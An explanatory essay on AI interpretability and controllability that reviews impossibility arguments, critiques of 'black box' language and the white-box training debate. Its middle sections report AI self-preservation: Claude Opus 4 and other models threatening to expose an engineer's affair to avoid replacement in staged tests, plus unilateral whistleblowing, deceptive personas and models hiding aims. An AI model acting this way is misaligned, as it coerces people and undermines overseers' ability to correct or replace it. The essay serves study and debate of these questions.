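These arguments treat understanding AI as an unsolved problem, not an impossible one. Saying that the field is 1/50 of the way to its goal implies that the goal can be reached. Soares has said that people could work out alignment given time and room to experiment, but that others will push capabilities past the danger point first. He also describes how a halt might end. Rival teams would develop detailed theories of how AI systems think and test them by predicting strange failures in advance, and regulators would then license the most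 convincing team to go a little further. He doubts that regulators could tell good theories from bad ones in anything like present conditions, so he would rather stop entirely and look for another route, such as copying human minds into computers. That doubt is about institutions, and it would remain even if every model were understandable in principle.

### Yampolskiy's two impossibilities

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that it is impossible to fully understand some AI decisions. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unexplainability to mean that, for certain decisions, no explanation can be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with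 superintelligent systems in unrestricted settings, and grants that a simple program that plays noughts and crosses is perfectly explainable.

His main example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgage applications based on a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight would be useless, and one that mentioned only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, he says, because the other 98 contributed too.

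But leaving something out doesn't make a statement false. Suppose the network approves anyone who scores at least 600, this applicant scores 590, and rerunning the network with an income £3,000 higher gives 604. Then "you would have got the loan if you had earned £3,000 more and nothing else had changed" is completely accurate, and any applicant can understand it. It is incomplete, but so is every explanation people give each other. Yampolskiy's dilemma depends on reading "100% accurate" as "complete", which makes his conclusion true but modest.

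He then compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (counting the empty one), so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same is true at any length, so some strings can't be compressed. An explanation has to be simpler than the model it explains, so some decisions should have no explanation.

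The counting is correct, but it applies to arbitrary strings, and training does not produce arbitrary weights. An explanation also does not have to let you recover every weight. The description "it doubles the input" fits both trained versions of the two-weight model, though their weights differ. For most purposes, the description is better because it leaves out the individual weights.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He argues that if decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. However, if a program has stopped and given an answer, a record of its steps proves that it gives that answer on that input, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof.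 There may be no proof that the decision was right, but hardly any human decision comes with one either. Yampolskiy also says that his mapping needn't preserve the meaning of the decisions, so it is hard to see what it establishes about explaining them.

Yampolskiy's argument from the gap in intelligence is more persuasive. Adults tell small children that a seed and an egg joined together in Mummy's tummy, because the children couldn't follow an account of DNA, and a superintelligent system might have to simplify its explanations for us in the same way. Nobody can rule this out, but it is a prediction about minds that don't exist yet, and one of his own examples counts against it. He imagines a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. A good player can follow those moves without having been able to find them. People also work in teams,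 write things down and use tools, so their understanding isn't limited to the seven or so items that one person can hold in mind.

Yampolskiy points out in a footnote that unpredictability is different from unexplainability, a distinction that people who call models inscrutable often miss. OpenAI's boat-racing program surprised its engineers but was easy to explain afterwards, and Transluce explained a model's mistake about decimals that hardly anyone would have predicted. A surprise shows that people's understanding was incomplete, but they may still be able to explain the behaviour later.

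Yampolskiy repeats both impossibility claims in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), as part of a larger case that people can't control advanced AI. If the arguments above fail, that case has to rest on its other parts. The 2019 paper also warns that an advanced system could tailor believable lies to the person asking for an explanation. That warning holds even if the arguments fail, and it is a good reason to check explanations against the model's internals.

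### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more formal impossibility argument comes from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that concerns what programs do and that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. "Never gives a harmful answer" looks like a property of this kind, so no procedure can sort all AI systems into safe and unsafe.

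Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explain why no verifier can correctly judge whether any given program is aligned. Suppose such a verifier existed. Someone could then write a program that runs a copy of the verifier on the program's own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned", and behaves perfectly if the verdict is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

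Rice's theorem implies that every verifier fails on some program, but a different verifier may succeed on that program. The theorem applies to all software, yet programmers still prove things about particular programs, such as that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print anything else.

Melo and colleagues therefore argue that developers should build systems that allow such proofs, instead of training an arbitrary system and trying to verify it afterwards. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes its calculation. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and in principle someone could check them all. This is impractical because even an input of 300 bits (fewer than 40 characters of text) has about 10^90 possibilities. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation, in which a second program,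 the judge, checks each answer before it goes out and replaces any bad one with a harmless substitute. The combined system is then aligned by construction, but only by the judge's standard. They admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge, which requires turning "aligned" into a rule that a computer can apply. An agent program that calls a model repeatedly may never stop, so they would limit the number of steps.

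In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee for one finite system doesn't extend to whatever the system turns into. He defines AGI as a system that can run any computation and keep rewriting itself. No algorithm, he argues, can use the fact that such a system is safe now to determine whether it will still be safe after its next change. He adds that having a second AGI supervise the first doesn't help, because the second would need a supervisor too. He concludes that only systems whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

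Gumbau Mezquita grants that someone could verify one fixed system at one moment, although the calculation may be too long to carry out. He describes his result about change as Rice's theorem applied one level up, so it has the same limit. It rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system, but it doesn't rule out a system that accepts a change only when it comes with a proof that the change is safe. He discusses this method, known as proof-carrying code, and considers it a sacrifice because a system restricted in this way is less general. His theorems support the claim that there is a trade-off between generality and certainty, which developers might accept.

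They also matter in practice for the models people use now. Companies keep releasing new versions of their language models, and a certificate for one version, with its fixed weights, doesn't cover the next.

### Arvan and the infinity of misaligned models

Other impossibility arguments start from the limits of evidence. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, trace most of the theorems they survey to a mismatch of sizes, as when there are only a few observations to choose between a vast number of patterns that fit them. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues from this mismatch that alignment is "a fool's errand", and he takes the same view of interpretability. He published his proof in the journal *AI & Society* and then summarised it for Scientific American in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025).

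The proof draws on a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if somebody examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two imply different colors for emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

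Arvan's version compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over them at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both fit everything anyone could have observed before that date. The date has passed, but the same argument can be made with any later one. Because there are infinitely many such rules, Arvan concludes that neither tests nor studies of a model's internals can ever reliably show that it is aligned. In the academic paper, he goes further and claims that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

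That last step is wrong because the number of alternatives doesn't determine their total probability. Suppose you give a probability of 1/2 to "this model will always be truthful", 1/4 to "it will start lying in year one", 1/8 to year two, 1/16 to year three, and so on. The infinitely many ways for the model to go wrong have a total probability of only 1/2. After one truthful year, the probability that it will always be truthful rises to 2/3. After two it is 4/5, and after three it is 8/9. Different starting probabilities would give different results, so the conclusion depends on what training tends to produce, which we can't learn by counting alternatives.

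The No Free Lunch theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy describe as a formal version of Goodman's riddle, have the same gap. If a rule gives a yes or a no for each of three inputs, and you have seen the first two answers, two rules fit what you saw, and they disagree about the third. If every rule is equally likely, no learner can predict the third answer better than a coin toss. Learners regularly do better in practice because the rules they encounter are not all equally likely.

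In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist recalls once thinking that alignment looked hopeless because human desires were such a tiny part of the space of possible goals. She now suggests rethinking any philosophy that implies the present situation is impossible. The pessimist answers that he disputes only her interpretation of that situation. He has a point, because a model may behave helpfully for reasons we wouldn't like. But we can't settle whether actual models do this with an argument about all possible goals.

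*A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) addresses the problem that "grue" looks more complicated than "green" only to people who already speak in terms of green. It proposes defining the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with what scientists can measure directly. If correct, this would give scientists a principled reason to prefer "green". Even if it fails, interpretability is no worse off than chemistry, since science has managed without such a reason.

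There is a better reason to treat AI models differently from emeralds. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, the questioner grants that we can trust simple explanations about gravity. But training can have complicated side effects, so we can't assume that a model has learned the simple rule. Arvan adds that a model with bad aims would have a motive to hide them until it had power. Unlike grue, "behave well until you can get away with it" is a familiar rule that people follow. This is a serious worry, but it is the same as Soares's worry about Bob and the army, and it doesn't depend on Goodman's argument or on there being infinitely many alternatives.

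Models also differ from emeralds in a way that weakens Arvan's argument. Nobody can look at tomorrow's emeralds, but developers already have a model's whole rule, because the weights determine what it does with every input. If the rule were written in ordinary code, you would find the line that checks the date without waiting for midnight. A network that switches to lying must also contain something that makes it switch. Arvan replies that networks are so complex that researchers have to interpret them largely by observing them. That describes the present difficulty well, but his proof requires that reading the rule from the weights be impossible, not just unsolved. He also cites a philosophical puzzle about whether any finite set of facts can determine which rule someone is following. If that puzzle prevents researchers from reading a model's rule from its weights, it also undermines the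 claim that a calculator does addition.

One reply on LessWrong disputes the assumption that engineers can rely only on testing. In 1994, Intel spent $475 million recalling its Pentium chip because of a fault in the division circuit. Testing such a circuit on every pair of 64-bit numbers, about 3 × 10^38 pairs, would take around 10^22 years at a billion pairs a second. Intel turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design is correct, and according to the reply, it went thirty years without another major recall over a design mistake. Similarly, the Rust programming language's compiler rejects programs that might contain certain memory errors.

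Unlike a division circuit, "aligned" has no exact specification. The reply concedes this, calling a method for superhuman AI "a much taller order". It adds that programmers recognised in the 1970s that they needed something better than testing to deal with memory errors, but that Rust became a realistic choice for most projects only in the last ten years or so. This precedent counts against the claim of impossibility, but the decades of delay tend to support Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that there is too little time.

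### What each claim means for research

If understanding AI models is an unsolved problem, a halt would give researchers time to work on it, and their progress could allow the halt to end. Someone who accepts that the problem is unsolved can still oppose a halt, as Amodei does, on the grounds that it isn't feasible or that the danger isn't great enough.

If understanding is impossible, a pause to finish the research makes no sense, and the choice is between stopping for good and living with systems nobody will ever understand. Arvan chooses the second. He thinks police, armies and social pressure can keep AI systems in line as they do people, by rewarding good behaviour and deterring bad. But on his own argument, nobody could know that this would work, because any evidence that a system responds to deterrence would also fit a system that will stop responding next January. Gumbau Mezquita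 recommends containing systems by limiting what they can do or how far ahead they can plan. Containment is also a research programme, and a useful one even if his theorems prove less than he hopes.

Doubts about a particular method are a separate matter. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reviews more than a decade of attempts to trace behaviour to particular neurons and circuits, and questions whether the effort is worthwhile. A funder who agrees can still think that models can be understood, and should move the money to other ways of studying them.

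Proofs of impossibility are still worth looking for. The mathematician David Hilbert spent decades trying to put mathematics on secure foundations, and he declared "We must know. We will know!" when Gödel had already found the theorem that showed his project could not succeed. If some kinds of safety guarantee are impossible, developers should find out before they depend on them. But nobody has yet shown that understanding AI models is impossible in general, and it would not cost much to keep trying. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a billion dollars for interpretability, which is about 0.4% of the quarter of a trillion dollars that, according to Arvan, was expected to be spent on AI research and development in 2025 alone.

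## The charge that talk of black boxes mystifies AI

Calls for more research, calls for a halt and claims that understanding is impossible all assume that people don't understand advanced models. Other critics, mostly scholars of media and technology, object to how people talk about that ignorance. They say calling AI a black box makes software seem magical and draws attention away from the people who chose its data, its instructions and its uses. Most of them accept that a network's weights are hard to read, but they worry that people stop asking certain questions once they hear that nobody understands the models.

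### Decisions that look like mysteries

In 2024 Elon Musk promised that his chatbot, Grok, would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. But according to Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, Grok was set apart by one line in its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. The line told Grok to give "truthful and based insights" and to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Anyone who read that line would have learned a good deal about why Grok talked the way it did, without studying the model's weights.

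Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, uses cases like this to separate transparency from interpretability. Transparency means disclosing what people decided: the system prompt, the training data, the company's standards for judging that data, and any changes it makes to a user's text before the model receives it or to the model's answer before the user sees it. A company could publish all of this without any scientific progress. Salvaggio adds that campaigners who complained about black boxes years ago were asking questions such as which data banks used to automate loan decisions, not about the mathematics inside neural networks.

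This is close to the difference between closed access and unreadable internals. Salvaggio also charges that when a company says nobody understands its model, people may not notice how much the company does understand and is keeping to itself.

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) examine how people come to trust systems they find mysterious. The title refers to talk that presents deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as "magical, outside the scope of present scientific knowledge, yet also deterministic". By "deterministic" they mean that the system supposedly detects patterns that reveal who people really are. One of their cases is the attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If developers claim that a network detects something in a face that humans can't, and nobody can say what it is, the person it labels is given no reasons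 that they could dispute. The mystery makes the result seem more impressive when it should make it seem less reliable, and it shields the people who chose to build the system from accountability.

Campolo and Crawford say that scientists, not just advertisers, contribute to the enchantment of AI. They say it takes hold when systems succeed, at least by their creators' narrow criteria. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, called deep learning "still a kind of magic" because nobody could say why it worked so well on real images and speech. Campolo and Crawford accept that a theory may eventually explain this success, but say that talk of magic already affects how people design and regard these systems.

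But people can also use magical language to criticise a technology. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in 1965 to attack its scientific standing, and Ali Rahimi of Google later used the same word to criticise how little researchers knew about why their models worked. Amodei and Yudkowsky stress people's ignorance of AI models as a reason not to trust them, whereas enchantment in Campolo and Crawford's sense also requires the claim that the mysterious system is right.

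### What happened in the blackmail test

Salvaggio's main example is a test that Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the system card, a document published with the model, Anthropic asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, and did so in 84% of runs in one version of the test.

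Axios' June 2025 column *Behind the Curtain* said that the company "doesn't know why its machine went rogue and malicious". Salvaggio replies that the testers had staged a drama with only two possible endings, blackmail or accepting shutdown, and that the model produced text to fit. He writes that the "black box is about statistics, not ethics". In his view, the model did not weigh a moral question, and the unexplained part is how training led it to link some words with others.

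Salvaggio makes the same point about another Anthropic test, in which Claude handled data from a made-up drug trial. Claude was instructed to "act boldly" in service of its values and to follow its conscience, and it wrote to the government and the news site ProPublica about what looked like fraud. Salvaggio says that in both tests the model generated text like the text it had received, even though it looks wicked in one and noble in the other.

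The system card confirms the most important part of Salvaggio's account. Anthropic says it designed the scenario so that the model's only options were blackmail or accepting replacement, and that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The Axios column mentions neither fact. Salvaggio could have strengthened his case by adding that Anthropic used the system prompt to tell the model to think about how whatever it did would affect its goals in the long run, which is a strong hint to a model that has just read about its own replacement.

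Other details fit his account less well. He writes that the model "inevitably" produced the threats, but it didn't in about one run in six. The 84% figure comes from the version in which the replacement shared the model's values, and the rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement did not share them. Earlier Claude models blackmailed less often.

The card also contains better evidence for his view that human decisions explain a lot. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were far too obedient to harmful instructions and would even plan terrorist attacks when told to. Anthropic says it largely fixed this, in part by restoring a dataset that someone had accidentally left out of training. Some early versions also took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because the training data included published transcripts of an experiment about one. Both problems had ordinary causes that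 the company could find and disclose, though they could have been mistaken for signs of a mysterious inner will.

In this case, most of the mystification came from the press. In the passage that gave the 84% figure, Anthropic also described how it had staged the test. It did not explain there why the model behaved as it did, and it said elsewhere in the card that it had not used most of its interpretability tools in the assessment. Nobody had yet investigated some of what Axios called the "Great Unknown."

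### What "we know how LLMs work" leaves out

Salvaggio writes that we know how large language models (LLMs) work, because "they associate words in a vast vector space". (A vector is a list of numbers, and the model represents each word as one.) But he also grants that Amodei "is speaking accurately" when he says that people don't understand these systems, and that nobody knows how neural networks process all the mathematics. He can hold both views because his account of word association describes how LLMs work in general, which doesn't explain why a model gives a particular answer. Axios is concerned with particular answers when it complains that experts "can't explain exactly why it chooses to say anything in particular".

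A comparison that Anthropic published later that month makes the gap clear. For Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, researchers gave 16 models a related scenario, in which the company's plans also conflicted with a goal that the model had been given. They again closed off the alternatives, for instance by implying that the chief executive and the board were out of reach. They ran the same prompt 100 times on each model. The rates of blackmail included:

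| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% |

All of these models associate words in a vector space, and all of them received the same prompt, so neither fact can explain why one blackmailed almost every time and another almost never. The prompt clearly matters, since no model misbehaved when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, and a small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate to 12%. But the differences in the table must come from the models themselves, and so from how their developers trained them.

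Salvaggio does mention training, and he proposes that what appears most often in the data happens most often in the output. But real employees who learn that they are about to lose their jobs seldom resort to blackmail, so this rule works only if the model treated the emails as the start of a thriller. That leaves unexplained why the model matched the prompt to thrillers and not to office correspondence. A story in which the assistant accepts its fate would also have suited the prompt. If "it produced text consistent with the scenario" explains the blackmail, the restraint and the whistleblowing equally well, it can't be used to predict which will occur.

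Anthropic gave more specific answers in 2026. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reprints a statement in which the company said it believed the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on survival. The company added that the later stages of training had made the problem neither worse nor better. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, this was because almost all of the training meant to make Claude 4 behave well had used ordinary chat, with no examples of a model acting through tools such as email. When researchers repeated a small version of that training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. This is good evidence that the training failed to remove the behaviour, but by itself it is weaker evidence that stories about evil machines caused it.

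This explanation supports Salvaggio, since it consists of learned associations and a gap in what a company chose to teach its model. It also shows that his 2025 account was incomplete, because nobody could have inferred the missing training examples from "LLMs associate words" without doing the research. Even a mundane explanation can be dramatized in human terms. Euronews (2026) introduced this one by asking whether readers had ever identified too strongly with a character in a book.

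In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the same kind of test. Its results are the closest thing to a reply from people who study model internals. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the activations typical of each emotion. In the blackmail scenario, the pattern for "desperate" rose sharply as the model noted how few minutes it had left and decided on blackmail.

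A pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it, so the team changed the patterns and ran the scenarios again. An early version of the model blackmailed in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. A moderate increase in "anger" also produced more blackmail, but a large one led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. Nobody could have predicted this last result from the general fact that models associate words. Olah and Lindsey both co-wrote the full paper on this work, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026).

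A critic might say that words like "desperate" are the kind of myth-making Salvaggio objects to. The team says its results don't show whether a model feels anything, and the experiment would have come out the same if the pattern had been labelled with a number instead. But the team also calls human-like reasoning about models "essential", which is a much larger claim than the experiment supports.

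Salvaggio is right that the test revealed no hidden conscience, but the danger doesn't depend on one. A program with access to an email account can send a threat whether or not it has considered the ethics, and the threat poses the same problem for the engineer who receives it.

The case also shows that transparency and interpretability can't replace each other. Anthropic published the code for its comparison of 16 models, so outsiders can read the prompt, but the prompt doesn't explain the differences between models. Even a complete map of the weights wouldn't reveal why the company had trained its model almost entirely on chat. Interpretability also depends on access. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed in 22% of runs, because Anthropic never released it.

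### Critics who stay outside the box

Offert and Dhaliwal make a related complaint about their own field, the critical study of AI in the humanities. If a model is a black box, typing in prompts and reading the answers can seem the only way to study it. Scholars who accept this, they argue, have little reason to develop new methods. Many present one bad answer as proof against a whole system, although the same prompt might produce a different answer next time. Others arrive at folk theories that seem to work but have nothing to do with how the software runs. Critics emphasized, for example, that image generators drew hands with too many fingers. Newer models draw hands correctly, so those critics have lost their evidence.

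Offert and Dhaliwal concede that it is hard to tell from a network's weights what it does or what data it learned from. But they point out other things to study. Developers reuse old designs and sometimes put whole earlier models inside new ones, and a commercial system is rarely a single network. They want scholars to learn more from technical fields and to read AI systems as closely as complicated books, but only hint at how to do this.

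The black-box premise doesn't have to lead to stagnation, since interpretability researchers accept much the same premise and respond by inventing tools to look inside models. Studying inputs and outputs is also fine if the study is large enough. Anthropic's comparison used only prompts and responses, and it showed that the prompt alone can't account for the blackmail. The bad habit Offert and Dhaliwal describe is mainly reliance on single examples.

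### False, misleading or self-serving

People who object to black-box talk may mean that it is false, that it is true but misleading, or that it is true but people repeat it because it benefits them. These objections often appear together in the same article, but each needs different evidence.

Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, says it is false to call deep learning a black box. In a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM, she calls it a "complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box" and says we know exactly how it works. She argues that it seems mysterious only because we expect to find our own concepts in it. We look inside a program that recognises dogs for a part that represents a wet nose, but there is no reason its parts should match our concepts. People once explained personality by blood and bile, and nobody would expect to find those in a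 network.

Hill is right that engineers can read every number and that a network may rely on features we have no words for. But if it does, we don't understand how it recognises dogs, so she has explained the difficulty without removing it. She also calls the search for meaningful features misguided, but later work counts against this. Researchers have found patterns for the Golden Gate Bridge and for desperation, although each is spread across many artificial neurons.

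Whether the phrase misleads depends on what people believe after hearing it. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, gives the example of researchers who described a program that plays the board game Go as working "without human knowledge", although people who understood the game had built the whole system. The researchers meant that it had learned without records of human games, but a casual reader could easily take them to mean more. Salvaggio shows that Axios left out the staging of the blackmail test. Neither example shows what readers concluded. To find out, someone could give one group the Axios account and another the same account with the two-option design included, then ask both how likely the model is to blackmail an ordinary user.

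If the phrase "black box" does mislead, the remedy is to say more precisely what nobody knows. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), Salvaggio contrasts two ways of describing the same failure. Blaming unknown weights in the network gives us less reason to trust the system, while announcing "the rise of deceptive machines" makes it sound powerful. He prefers the first description, which stresses ignorance, so he objects mainly to talk of minds and schemes.

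The charge of self-interest extends beyond companies to researchers and critics. David Sacks made it against Anthropic, and Salvaggio says that awe helps to sell AI. Thais says that plentiful funding and impatient investors reward researchers who exaggerate. Offert and Dhaliwal borrow the term "criti-hype" for an arrangement in which critics need alarming technology to criticise and companies enjoy looking powerful. They say that researchers who build tools to explain AI also need it to be a black box, since otherwise nobody would need the tools.

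With so many interested parties, we can't tell much about who is right from their motives. A plumber who says your pipe is leaking stands to gain from the repair, but you can still check the pipe. Salvaggio himself writes that people who worry about AI risk are not mostly "cynics and frauds", and he notes that without awe, a lack of control just makes a product shoddy. Thais attributes some of the magical language to a real lack of mathematical understanding. The practical problem with self-interest is that companies decide who gets to inspect their closed models.

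## The case that models can be steered without being fully understood

Yudkowsky, Soares and Clark all treat ignorance of a model's internals as a reason to doubt that people can control it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that control doesn't depend on understanding those internals. Belrose led interpretability research at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, so she knew how little researchers could explain. She and Pope called AI models "white boxes" because developers can calculate how to change the weights to get the behaviour they want, even if nobody knows what the weights do. Their argument can sound similar to Andreessen Horowitz's false claim to the American and British governments that year, but Andreessen Horowitz said that the black-box problem had been solved.

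### The white-box argument

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so safety depends on noticing bad behaviour, choosing a correction and applying it. She thinks people can do this far better with AI than with children or pets. Nobody can observe most of the about 86 billion neurons in a human brain or adjust the connections between them. Parents therefore have to rely on examples, rewards and punishments, and a rebellious child may do the opposite of what they intended. AI developers can read and change every weight in a model, and they can use an algorithm to calculate which changes would most improve the model's score on any criterion they choose.

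She also claims that training is "almost impossible to trick". A child can hide a bad intention from a parent, but training uses everything a model computes on the way to its answer to work out how to change the model. If a model were secretly planning to kill you, she argues, training would almost surely make it less likely to do so. Training tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and such a plan does not improve people's ratings of the model's answers.

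Belrose used this argument to oppose a pause. If researchers learn to align models by correcting real ones, a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she considered pretty well aligned already. She pointed to the years before 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose models to experiment on and, in her view, produced mostly useless or misleading theory. Her later essay with Pope, "AI is easy to control", put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, as Byrnes (2023) notes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

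### What backpropagation makes cheap

The technical part of the argument is about cost. Take the model that multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another, and start the weights at 2 and 0.5. Given an input of 1 it outputs 1, but the right answer is 2, so the squared error is 1. Someone who could only run the model could still find the slope for each weight by finite differences, which means nudging one weight at a time and measuring the change:

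- With no nudge, the error is 1.
- With the first weight at 2.01, the output is 1.005 and the error is about 0.990, so the slope is about −1.
- With the second weight at 0.51, the output is 1.02 and the error is about 0.960, so the slope is about −4.

That takes three runs for two weights, and n + 1 runs for n weights. Backpropagation gets the same slopes from one run by working backwards from the error. The slope of the error with respect to the output is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. A small change in the first weight changes the output by 0.5 times that amount, so its slope is −2 × 0.5 = −1. A small change in the second weight changes the output by 2 times that amount, so its slope is −2 × 2 = −4.

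In a network with many layers, the calculation for each layer reuses the slopes from the layer after it. Working backwards therefore costs roughly twice as much as running the model, which makes the total about three times the cost of a run however many weights there are. If a model with a billion weights took one second to run, finite differences would need about 32 years to find the direction of a single training step. Backpropagation would need about three seconds. (Trial and error can be less laborious than this, for instance by nudging all the weights at random together, but each run then yields only one number about a billion weights.)

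Nobody can calculate slopes through a human rater's mind in this way. To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers commonly train a second network to imitate the raters and use its scores to adjust the chatbot. They can still calculate how each of the chatbot's weights affects its chances of giving a highly scored answer. But the calculation takes the scores as given, so if raters prefer confident mistakes to honest doubt, training will push the chatbot toward confident mistakes. Belrose claims that a secret plot wouldn't improve ratings. That may be true of a plot to commit murder, but flattery and concealment can improve them.

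Soares, who said he had only skimmed the joint essay, took "white box" to mean that people could see what was going on inside a model. He replied that having the weights was a reason for hope, but that interpretability was progressing too slowly to justify much hope. Pope answered that white-box optimisation controls things better than black-box optimisation, even when the person using it "has no idea how the system functions internally", and that this argument had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability. Belrose and Pope can therefore accept nearly everything Amodei says about opacity, but they disagree with people who infer from opacity that models are hard to control.

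### A terabyte of code

Belrose's wording had made the misreading easy. She wrote that neural networks are just a special type of computer program, which we can "analyze and manipulate" however we want "at essentially no cost". Steven Byrnes, a much more pessimistic safety researcher, objected that people who try to analyse these programs spend months on small parts of them. He compared her claim to saying that you can pick up a suitcase full of money at no cost because you're walking past the dumpster it's in, even though you don't know it's there.

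Byrnes then proposed giving software engineers a one-terabyte compiled program, letting them do anything with it, and asking whether it is closer to a white box or a black box. The engineers could look at every bit and step through the program as it runs, but Byrnes predicted that most would still call it closer to a black box.

Belrose answered that the comparison leaves out differentiability, the property that lets backpropagation calculate a slope for every weight. To change what a terabyte of compiled code does, someone would first have to work out a good deal about it. She could change a network with a trillion weights by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of what she wanted. If she suspected that fine-tuning had only hidden the old behaviour, she could have the tuned model write text and train a new network on that text, though she admitted this would take a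 lot of computing. The new network could still learn any unwanted behaviour that showed in the text, but not behaviour that left no trace there.

Byrnes replied that being easy to mould has hardly anything to do with being a white box. Putting knobs on the outside of a sealed box doesn't let anyone see inside it. A simple thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, yet anyone can understand it after a thirty-second explanation. He is right about ordinary usage, and his examples separate ease of understanding from ease of adjustment, which the term "white box" runs together. A language model is hard to explain but easy to adjust.

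In his later post, Byrnes asked everyone to stop using both terms and agree on two facts. The first is that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it doesn't output "banana". The second is that developers can view all the model's weights and activations and train it by gradient descent, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. One reader thought a decade of interpretability research might be enough for the first problem, which was a disagreement about timing. Byrnes added that neither fact should be enough by itself to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

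Byrnes also questions the comparison with raising children. Belrose finds it encouraging that crude methods usually produce decent adults, since developers have much better ones. Byrnes thinks most of the credit belongs to drives that evolution built into children, so parents' success is little evidence of what rewards and punishments can do alone. Belrose partly answers this by treating those drives as a crude form of white-box optimisation, in which a simple reward system adjusts the brain's circuits directly and reliably produces traits such as empathy for friends. But nobody knows how to write down the drives behind compassion. Byrnes points out that human raters instead supply the preferences of adults, and the success of the innate reward system is weak evidence that rewards based on those preferences will work.

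### Whether good behaviour lasts

Soares's more serious objection would apply even if training worked perfectly on every example. Extending his comparison with evolution, he argued that the fact that squirrels don't invent birth control is no evidence about what they would do if they became much cleverer. He also imagined training an AI on a detailed record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts. The AI might copy von Neumann's habits of thought so well that it noticed it wasn't human, and then ask, as he might have, whether it wanted to help the strange beings trying to use it.

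Pope rejected the comparison with squirrels because evolution and gradient descent are different processes, and the results of one don't predict the results of the other. He also argued that models can easily learn human values and use them to make decisions, so a model would acquire them before it became capable of destroying civilisation. Soares agreed that an AI would work out what people want, but denied that it would care. Belrose regards this distinction between playing a nice character and having nice goals as misleading. She says that internalising a goal roughly means continuing to pursue it in new situations, so the question is how neural networks generalise, which researchers already know a fair amount about.

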